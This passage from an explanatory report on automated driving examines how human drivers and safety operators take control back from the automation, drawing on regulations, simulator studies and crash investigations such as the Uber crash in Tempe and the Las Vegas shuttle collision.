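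The binding version was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its evidence that the system is safe and its monitoring of cars in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech lists managing transitions between automated and manual driving among the requirements, but gives no minimum warning time in seconds. In principle, an evidence-based approach leaves more room for adaptive warnings than a fixed period does, though manufacturers would have to show that they can reliably predict takeover time.

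The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the systems of vehicles that are automated but not fully, so these rules do not determine how long a Level 3 driver gets to take over.

### Level 2 cars and the Xiaomi crash

None of these periods applies to Level 2 cars. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver is expected to be in control at all times, according to the text on EUR-Lex. If a warning does come, it can be too late to help much.

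This appears to have happened in a crash in China on 29 March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving at about 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, with its Level 2 motorway assistance on, when it approached roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver then took control. A few seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died.

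The exact interval matters. If it was three seconds, the car was about 97 metres from the barrier when the warning came. Hard braking at 8 m/s² from 116 km/h takes about 65 metres, which would have left 32 metres, or one second, for the total delay. If it was two seconds, even immediate full braking would barely have stopped the car in time. The driver did take over, so a slow response may not explain the crash. A Level 2 driver who waits for a warning before looking for danger may have no time left to respond.

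### Stopping without the driver

If a Level 3 driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Stopping away from moving traffic is usually safest, but the road may not have a hard shoulder, and reaching one may require a lane change, which needs working sensors and a suitable gap. The United Nations regulation lists the hard shoulder and the area beside the road as possible stopping places, but also the slowest lane and the car's own lane.

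A car that stops in its own lane becomes a hazard like the broken-down lorry in the opening example. If a van blocks an approaching driver's view and swerves out at the last moment, the driver gets very little warning of the stationary car. Hazard lights help only when other road users can see them, which they can't from behind the van. The people in the stopped car are also at risk, and anyone who gets out may step into moving traffic.

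Newer rules are meant to make such stops less common. China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in July 2026, which takes effect in July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. New types of vehicle must comply from that date and all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which also describes what a Level 3 car must do if the driver does not take over. The car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, though it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driver cannot use the automation again until they have restarted the car.

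SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes guidance on the new UN regulation, rejects a lower stopping standard for systems that have a person available to take over. Every system would have to aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it, whether or not it relies on such a person.

Drivers who respond late add another danger, because they may try to take control after the manoeuvre has begun. The Chinese standard does not allow the car to block them, and UN Regulation 157 also lets the driver override the system at any time, which is necessary in case the car is making a mistake. But a driver who has just woken up and grabs the wheel while the car is crossing to the hard shoulder may steer back into a lane without knowing what is in it. If the car is slowing down safely, it may be better to let it finish.

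## Noticing a failure when there is no warning

Safety drivers and Level 2 drivers often have to notice for themselves that the automation has failed, and none of the other steps in a takeover can begin until they do. This part of the delay is the hardest to measure, and it has no upper limit because an operator may never notice the failure.

### What the operator has to notice

A takeover request starts at a definite moment and has only one meaning. A silent failure comes with no such signal, so the operator must notice it by continually comparing the vehicle's behaviour with what a good driver would do. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its 2026 rules on automated vehicles, says that a test driver must monitor the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automation handles traffic.

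Some failures show up as a wrong movement, such as a drift out of the lane, but in others the vehicle continues as before. A car that has not detected a stopped lorry looks at first like one that is about to brake for it, and an operator who waits to see whether it brakes has less distance left to stop.

Even a wrong movement takes time to recognise if it is small. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) discuss the idea that drivers add up signs of error until there are enough to act on, so a slow drift takes longer to provoke a response than a sharp swerve. They cite work by Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. When the cruise control failed silently, drivers took longer to brake than when driving manually, possibly because they expected the system to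 deal with the closing gap and so did not count it as a sign of trouble.

An operator who misses a warning is in much the same position as one who never received it. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) put 40 people in a simulator whose automation switched off on a bend, with a sound and an icon on the central display. Half said afterwards that they had not seen the icon. Without the sound, those 20 people would have had no warning. The car unintentionally left its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful.

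### An experiment on silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues measured how long people take to notice a steering error. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a simulator while a car drove itself round a bend on a three-metre-wide road at 8 m/s (29 km/h). Five to nine seconds into each 15-second drive, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards the edge. The error built up over half a second, so there was no jolt to alert them.

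Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took control by pulling a paddle behind it. Control passed to them immediately, so the measured time was almost entirely the time they took to notice the failure, decide and move a finger.

The failure had 28 versions. Without steering, the car would have left the road after 2.2 seconds in the most severe version and 19.5 seconds in the mildest. The researchers treated the car as a single point, so half of a real car would have been over the edge by then. Each participant did 96 drives with no other task and 96 while listening to a stream of letters, pressing a button for either of two target letters and keeping count of each.

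Without the listening task, the average result followed a straight line:

**time left at takeover = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available**

The time available runs from the start of the failure to the moment the car would leave the road. For three of the failures, the formula gives these averages:

| Time available | Response time | Time left at takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
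| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

Drivers responded 0.64 seconds later for each extra second they had available. For takeover requests, McDonald and colleagues found a delay of about 0.27 seconds per extra second. The experiments differed too much for a precise comparison, but a larger effect makes sense for silent failures because a slow drift gives the driver less to see, whereas a takeover request is just as loud when the hazard is far away.

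Participants responded about 0.2 seconds later on average when doing the listening task, and their timing probably varied more. With the same time left, they also turned the wheel about 12% less than they did without the task. The task didn't require them to look at anything or take a hand off the wheel, so a safety driver who is looking at the road may still respond late if their mind is on something else.

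Mole and colleagues also estimated that about 61% of the variation in the time left at takeover was within the same person from one drive to the next, and 35% was between people. These shares are approximate because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a company could not eliminate slow responses just by hiring quick people.

Participants went off the road in only 0.25% of the drives, but they experienced 192 failures in about an hour, with no traffic and little to look at but the road. The researchers therefore used their statistical model to estimate what would happen in less favourable conditions, assuming that a car leaves the road if the driver takes over with less than half a second to spare. When drivers have two seconds to respond to a failure, the model predicts that 1.3% of cars leave the road if the drivers are not doing the listening task and 4.4% if they are.

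The predicted outcome is much worse when the driver is surprised. The researchers added one second, roughly how much longer people need for an unexpected takeover than for one they have practised. They applied this delay to cars that suddenly stop turning on two typical British bends, one on a rural road at 60 mph and one on a motorway at 70 mph. In more than 75% of these failures, the car would leave its lane.

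That figure extrapolates from young volunteers at 29 km/h to motorway speeds, so it is not a forecast. The simulator also lacked the motion and sound that might alert a driver in a real car. The calculation does show how little time is left for any delay caused by surprise. On the motorway bend, the car would leave its lane after 2.7 seconds, and according to the formula, even a driver who expects the failure takes over with only 1.3 seconds left.

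### How good performance wears down attention

The less often an automated system fails, the more likely the person watching it is to miss a failure, and real automation may run for hours or weeks without a serious error. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal Uber crash, reviews research on this problem. It uses the term automation complacency for poor monitoring of an automated system, typically one that rarely fails. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in simulated industrial work.

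This is awkward for companies that test automated vehicles, because every improvement in the software makes the safety driver's job harder. In a book chapter on automated vehicles, Merat and Louw add that relying on automation for too long can lead to fatigue, confusion and loss of skill.

A driver may fail to step in because they aren't paying attention or because they trust the car too much. Watching a system that needs no help is dull, so people's eyes and thoughts wander. Someone who does keep watching may see a hazard but assume the car will handle it, as it has every time before. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can catch inattention but not excessive trust. The NTSB named both inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

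Experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden suggest that supervising an automated car is not always enough to prevent a crash. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis, analysed four experiments on a test track and on public roads. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. In the version that corresponds to Level 2, participants supervised a car that drove very reliably until they met an object that they had to avoid themselves, and a notable number of them hit it.

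These drivers were supervising the car, not reading or watching a film. Some may have seen the object but expected the car to avoid it, and realised too late that it would not. They were in a real vehicle, so the weak sense of danger in a simulator cannot explain the crashes, but people on a test track may still assume that nobody would let them hit anything solid.

When the car issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. The request came early enough for the drivers to be driving manually when they met the object, so this result doesn't show that a last-second alarm would have prevented the other crashes. Pipkorn concludes that a clear and timely request makes drivers understand that they must now act. It also gives them time to settle into manual driving, since for up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary manual driving.

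### What companies' records leave out

The short response times of professional test drivers, such as the 1.14-second average mentioned earlier, come largely from reports that companies filed in California. The state required every company testing automated vehicles on public roads to report its disengagements each year. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the early reports also had to state how long the driver took to take manual control.

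Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average of 0.83 seconds in the first of these reports. The spread of times was similar across companies, but the times varied with the type of disengagement, the type of road and the distance the cars had driven autonomously. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, used data from 2014 to 2017, the source of the 1.14-second figure, and found larger differences between companies. The slowest manufacturer's average was nearly four times the fastest's, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one company's drivers.

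A more serious limitation is that Favarò and colleagues analysed the time from the disengagement, when the vehicle asked the driver to take control. This measures how fast a professional responds to an alarm, but leaves out the time when something was already wrong and neither the driver nor the system had recognised it.

The definition in the California Code of Regulations also covered cases in which the driver decided that leaving the automation on was no longer safe. For these, a response time measured from disengagement means very little. Suppose a test car starts drifting towards a barrier. The safety driver notices after 1.5 seconds, hesitates for another second, then grabs the wheel, which switches the automation off at once. Measured from disengagement, the response time is zero, although the car had been drifting for 2.5 seconds.

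The reports also omit failures that nobody noticed, because a failure that the driver missed and caused no harm produced no disengagement. The average therefore does not show how long a safety driver takes to deal with a silent failure, and an instructor who quoted it would give trainees a false idea of how much time they have.

California has since dropped these reports. The California DMV explains that they covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and did not provide meaningful safety insights. Under the 2026 rules, companies instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must still test with a safety driver before testing without one, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

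### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a safety driver to notice a hazard happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automation struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crossing. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and had reached about 72 km/h. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the safety driver.

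| Time | Automation | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 s before impact | Driving normally | Looked down |
| 5.6 s before | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s before | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s before | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s before | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
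| 1.2 s before | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait | Still looking down |
| About 1 s before | Waiting | Looked up |
| 0.2 s before | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Disengaged | Began to steer left |
| Impact | | Hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h |
| 0.7 s after | | Braked |

The system detected the pedestrian early but never correctly identified what she was doing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road anywhere but at a crossing. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

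Uber built in the one-second wait because it was worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When avoiding a collision called for very hard or very sudden braking, the system delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. It gave no alert when the wait began. In Tempe, the car travelled almost 19 metres during that second.

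Even after the wait, the system did not brake hard. Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking would prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late for that. The car had been slowing slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's automation was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car's standard equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy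 pedestrian or slowed considerably.

Uber's safety driver was the main protection in an emergency. The company expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. Even a fully attentive driver following that rule would have intervened late.

She was not attentive. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

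Once she looked up, she began to steer within about one second and braked about 0.7 seconds after that. Her response time would be only 0.18 seconds if measured from the alert, as in the Californian figures, even though the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. She had also responded to an alarm about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging.

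An attentive driver would probably have had enough time. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This estimate seems cautious, because at the braking rate that police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop. The last moment for full braking was therefore closer to 2.6 seconds after the curve. Even 2.6 seconds is not long for someone who has to spot a pedestrian at night and realise that the car is not going to brake.

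### What the NTSB said about oversight

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

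Lack of training was not among the causes. The safety driver had completed a course of at least three weeks, which included a closed track where motorised dummies moved out in front of the car to teach trainees to look for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber also taught its safety drivers to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake to take over quickly. She had driven the route 73 times with the automation on, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience or ignorance of the system as factors. She knew how to respond in time, but keeping hands near the wheel saves only a fraction of a second and does not help a driver who is not looking at the road.

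Uber could have found out that the driver in the Tempe crash was not watching the road, because every test car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the rule against phones through such checks. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe driver. She had a clean disciplinary record, and at the end of 2017 Uber had given her a reward for her overall performance.

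About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and made notes on the system's behaviour. Uber simplified that job with a tablet and gave it to the safety driver, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the safety driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who could watch the road and whose presence reminded the driver to do the same.

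When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second wait and left the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on.

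## How the vehicle releases control

After noticing the danger and reaching for the controls, an operator still has to get the vehicle to release control. Steering, braking, pressing the accelerator and pressing a button can each release different automated functions. In some cars, the effect of an input also depends on whether the driver is holding the wheel.

### Override and disengagement

A driver who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry while using ordinary cruise control overrides the system. The system stays on, and the car returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal. Pressing the off button disengages the system, and the driver must then control the speed manually.

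If the driver relaxes after overriding the automation in an emergency, the automation may resume the part of the driving that the driver has just corrected, whereas after a disengagement nobody steers unless the driver does. One movement can both override and disengage the automation, and drivers usually act a moment before it switches off.

The automation can also stop without any action by the driver. Fortune (2022) reports on 16 Tesla crashes under investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On average, Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, turned off less than a second before impact. The average does not show whether the driver or the system ended the automation, but either way the driver had almost no time to use manual control. One second of hard braking reduces speed by less than 30 km/h. A record that the automation was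 off at the moment of a crash is therefore weak evidence of whether the driver or the system was in control just before it.

### What each control releases

For cars approved under United Nations rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out how the system must respond to each driver input at Level 2, and UN Regulation No 157 does the same for Level 3.

| Driver's input | Level 2 car | Level 3 car |
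| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake pedal | Braking harder than the system ends speed control until the driver reactivates it | Braking harder than the system overrides speed control, and switches everything off if the driver is also holding the wheel |
| Steering | Overrides steering assistance, with a force of at most 50 newtons | Switches everything off if force and duration pass the manufacturer's threshold |
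| Accelerator | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards | May override speed control, and then switches everything off if the driver is also holding the wheel |
| Button or stalk | Switches the system off at any time | Switches the system off, for example after a long press, a double press or a press on two buttons at once |
| Holding the wheel without steering | Releases nothing | Switches everything off during a takeover request, if the system confirms that the driver is attentive |

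Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car has both hands in their lap, sees a stopped lorry and stamps on the brake. The car brakes as hard as the driver wants and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering because otherwise nobody would be. When the driver grabs the wheel with a foot still on the brake, the steering assistance ends as well. A driver who does not expect this may be holding the wheel too loosely.

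A light press on the brake may not be enough to override the automated system. For example, if the car is already slowing at 3 m/s² and the driver presses only hard enough for 2 m/s², the driver has not overridden the system.

The button is a poor choice in an emergency. Requiring a long or double press protects against accidental activation, but it takes time and does nothing to avoid the obstacle. Braking or steering starts the evasive manoeuvre and releases control with the same movement.

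The 50-newton limit for Level 2 steering is roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, it produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, nearly five times the 2 newton-metres at which some research simulators hand over control. Manufacturers can choose a lower limit. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, notes that lane-keeping systems from different manufacturers resist the driver to different degrees, so a driver used to one car may apply too little force in another.

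The United Nations regulation for Level 3 cars does not specify how hard or how long a driver must steer to override the system. The manufacturer chooses the force and duration, and must vary them according to whether the driver seems attentive. It must justify these values to the technical service that tests the car for approval, but the regulation does not require it to publish them. The duration adds directly to the total delay. If a system ignored steering inputs shorter than 0.2 seconds, a car at 30 m/s would travel six metres before the driver's steering took effect.

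The system judges attentiveness by where the driver is looking or how they are moving their head. Looking at the road ahead or at the mirrors counts as attentive. A driver who responds to a takeover request by taking the wheel while still reading a phone should therefore not receive control, unless they also steer or brake hard enough to override the system.

The override and deactivation rules in both regulations set no maximum time for the release itself. If no release time has been published for a vehicle, a test organisation has to measure it.

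### When the system holds on

Under UN Regulation 157, the driver may override the system at any time, with some exceptions. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. If it is carrying out an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the risk has passed. The manufacturer may use a different procedure after a severe failure, but must declare it to the approval body.

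These exceptions protect a driver who looks up from a film and swerves towards a car in the next lane, but the wheel may also resist just when the driver most wants to turn it. The resistance prevents a crash if the system has detected the other car correctly, but delays the driver if the sensors are wrong. The driver cannot quickly tell which is the case, and someone who has never felt the resistance may mistake it for a steering fault.

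### Not knowing what is still switched on

Steering to avoid something may switch off the steering assistance but leave the speed control on. The car keeps its speed and feels much as it did before, but it no longer follows the lane. At 30 m/s, a car angled one degree away from the road's direction starts to leave an ordinary motorway lane in less than two seconds.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported Autopilot crashes from 2018 to 2023. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, by accident or without knowing it, while the cruise control stayed on. Some drivers had turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and others had made enough small inputs to change the car's direction. Of the 55 crashes that investigators analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the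 override. Most involved a single car running off the road, and the 55 crashes caused one recorded injury and no deaths.

This is mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken or unsure about what the automation is doing. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) uses the related term mode error for acting as though the system were in a different state than it is. A driver may also make the opposite mistake, believing that a touch on the accelerator has switched everything off, and be surprised when the car returns to its set speed.

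NHTSA attributed the 111 crashes to inattentive drivers combined with Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. This makes it harder to drift off the road without noticing, but a driver who has steered round an obstacle must expect the assistance to return. Tesla recalled its Autopilot cars in December 2023. NHTSA describes the remedy as intended to improve the warnings and reduce mode confusion.

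The United Nations rules address part of the problem by limiting which functions can stay on. When a Level 3 system switches off, it may not drop automatically into a lower level of continuous automation, so the driver takes over both steering and speed. Emergency braking and similar safety systems must stay available. At Level 2, the off button also ends both steering and speed assistance, but a steering input is only required to override the steering assistance. If speed control alone stays on, the regulation treats the car as temporarily at Level 1.

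While the system is active, a Level 3 car must show a symbol, along with a signal that the driver can see without looking away from the road, such as a light on the rim of the steering wheel. During a takeover request, that signal must change, for example by flashing or turning a different colour. The request must also include a sound or vibration. After four seconds at most, it must become more insistent and include vibration or another warning that the driver can feel.

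When the system switches off, the vehicle can confirm this visually just by removing the active symbol. It must normally also play a sound, unless the driver is responding to a takeover request that already included one. After such a request, the only sign that the driver now has control may therefore be the symbol disappearing while they are looking at the road. The Level 2 regulation requires clear information about whether the system is active or on stand-by but lets manufacturers choose between lights, sounds and vibration.

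Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested one such display with eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority. The assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel while a hidden driver simulated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. A tablet turned white for manual driving, purple when the system was available, blue when it was active, orange for a takeover request, and red for a more urgent one. The blue, orange and red loosely followed the displays of Mercedes and BMW. The assessors switched the system on or off by pressing two buttons on the wheel with their thumbs.

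Awareness of the mode was one of the main themes in the assessors' comments as they drove. But the dummy wheel never gave them real control, so the study could not show whether the colours prevent mistakes in an emergency. Under the UK government Code, test vehicles should indicate clearly whether they are in manual or automated mode, and give an audible warning when the technology fails.

### Instant and shared handovers

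In most simulator experiments, the vehicle hands over all control at the driver's first deliberate input. Engineers call this traded control. The alternative is haptic shared control, in which the system keeps applying a gentle force to the steering wheel so the driver can feel which way it is steering. The driver can follow this force or push against it.

Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, compared the two types of handover with 30 drivers in a moving simulator. Van Dintel's master's thesis (2019) describes the method. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver did another task. A beep and a flashing icon then signalled the driver to take over, five or seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Each driver did ten takeovers with each type of handover.

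In both versions, the driver took over by applying more than 2 newton-metres to the wheel or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The instant handover then switched off all assistance. The shared handover switched off the speed control but reduced the steering to gentle guidance, which held the car in its lane until the driver steered towards the next lane, and then helped with the lane change.

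With shared control, drivers swerved less and turned the wheel more slowly. They left a larger gap to the stationary vehicle ahead, but passed closer to its side. They did not respond any sooner, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This is to be expected, because the guidance began only after their first input, so it could not help them notice the danger or decide what to do.

The drawback was that driver and system pushed against each other more in the five-second takeovers than in the seven-second ones. One likely reason is that the system planned every lane change to last four seconds. A driver who responded after two seconds had only three left, so they had to turn more sharply than the planned path. A system that adapted its path to the time available might avoid some of this conflict.

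Guidance aimed specifically at avoiding the obstacle can have a larger effect. In *Impact of Haptic Guidance on Driving Performance after a Take Over Request* (2022), 23 people rode in a simulated car at 80 km/h until a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, four and a half seconds away. They had been doing either nothing or one of three tasks, such as typing text backwards on a phone.

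| Task before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Looking at a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Searching a bag by hand | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The reduction was statistically significant for all three tasks. With guidance, drivers began steering about 0.3 seconds sooner after looking at a phone, but there was no reliable difference in the other conditions. Most of the benefit therefore came from better steering rather than a quicker start. Nearly three quarters of the unguided attempts ended in a collision, even though drivers began steering after 0.9 to 1.4 seconds on average. This suggests the simulated manoeuvre was unusually difficult, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to real cars.

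The guidance also worked because the system had the boxes' locations. After a silent failure, shared control would pull the driver towards the system's wrong path. For such failures, a safety driver probably needs a handover that removes the system's influence completely.

People also differ in how they cope with a wheel that pushes back. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers and found that shared control improved safety overall. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, shared control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. They suggest training drivers to use shared control.

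*Shared control versus traded control in driving* presents a debate that De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink have held in their lectures for ten years. One argues that shared control may remedy the known pitfalls of automation, and another disagrees. The Level 3 regulation allows a limited form of shared control, in which the car keeps correcting the steering for a while after the system switches off and gradually reduces its help so that the driver gets used to steering again.

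### The Las Vegas shuttle collision

Some automated vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so the operator can take control only with separate equipment. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes a collision that occurred when that equipment was out of reach.

On 8 November 2017, a small Navya shuttle was carrying seven passengers and an attendant round a fixed route in central Las Vegas. It was the shuttle's first day of service with the public. The attendant, who worked for the transport company Keolis, had two ways to intervene:

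- **Emergency-stop buttons on the wall.** Pressing one turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights.
- **A hand-held controller.** Pressing its "operator presence" button put the shuttle in manual mode. The attendant could then steer it, sound the horn or open the doors. Letting go of the control button applied the emergency brake.

The controller was in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment.

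The shuttle turned into a street where a lorry was reversing into an alley. Its sensors detected the lorry at 45 metres, and it began to slow at 30. It was about to stop three metres from the lorry, as programmed, when the attendant pressed an emergency-stop button as a precaution. The lorry kept moving. The attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant hit the window to get the driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre struck it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

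The automation and the emergency stop had both worked as intended, but stopping does not help when the danger is moving towards the vehicle. The attendant needed to warn the lorry driver or reverse the vehicle, and could not do either with the wall buttons.

Eleven seconds is slightly longer than the ten seconds that a Level 3 driver has to respond to a takeover request. If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could probably have sounded the horn in one or two seconds. Moving the shuttle would have taken longer, because he would have had to fetch the controller, activate manual mode, check the road behind and reverse, and probably undo the emergency stop first. He would also have lost the seconds when it still seemed that the lorry would stop. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time.

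Inexperience with the controller does not explain this, because he had trained with the manufacturer's engineers, and attendants regularly used the controller to park the shuttle or steer it round obstacles. But he said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched Keolis's policy. Three months earlier, when applying to import the shuttle, the company had told NHTSA that trained attendants would be in a position to take control if needed.

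The NTSB attributed the collision to the lorry driver, who had backed into the alley expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It said a contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Afterwards, Keolis told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it available. This saves the time needed to fetch it, but only if attendants know they are allowed to use it in an emergency.

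## What happens between the first input and safety

A driver who has braked and switched off the automation is still moving towards the hazard. The brakes take time to slow the car, and the driver may brake too gently at first or steer too far.

### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou used recordings from cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In about a third of the recordings openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only logged what the driver and the car's factory system did. The 364 drivers recorded 16,446 takeovers in 99 car models. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle.

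Most of these takeovers had an ordinary reason, such as a turn, a lane change or a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded those and analysed the 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane. Reviewers labelled 325 of the recordings a second time without seeing the first labels, and the two labels matched in 79% of cases, so the analysis probably still includes a few planned manoeuvres.

The car was still closing on the vehicle ahead in 2,031 of these takeovers, and in 78.5% of those the time to collision fell lower after disengagement than before it. This is partly unavoidable, because if the time to collision is still falling when the automation switches off, its lowest value has to come later, however well the driver responds. The typical driver's first input comes only 0.08 seconds before disengagement, which is too little time to reverse the fall.

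The duration of the decline is more informative. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision fell until about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The conflicts took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and an estimated quarter lasted more than five seconds. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing the gap or the time to collision had returned to its level before the takeover. The gap could still be uncomfortably small at that point.

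The 1.2 seconds is the low point of a curve averaged over many takeovers, and the 2.1 seconds is an estimate of the time until the conflict ended. Neither is a reaction time. Individual drivers may have reached their own low point much sooner or later than 1.2 seconds. The recordings show the end of the conflict in only 1,021 of the 2,031 cases. In 772 others, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data, perhaps because it had turned off, and the estimate assumes those conflicts would have ended like the rest. In the 994 cases where the same vehicle stayed in view for five seconds, the median was 1.9 seconds.

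Most conflicts were mild. Across all takeovers in which the car closed on another vehicle, the median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after. Wang and Zhou therefore also reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins, unusual movements or a strong response by the driver. The most common situation was a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead (323 cases). After the takeover, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of these cases.

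In 97 of the rapid approaches, a vehicle that was plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared late or did not match. These look like silent failures, but the recordings cannot show what the car's own system had detected.

All the drivers were using Level 2 systems, so the results do not cover someone who takes over after watching a film. Many of the recordings came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who probably know their systems better than most drivers do. The recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

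### Why the danger can grow while the driver brakes

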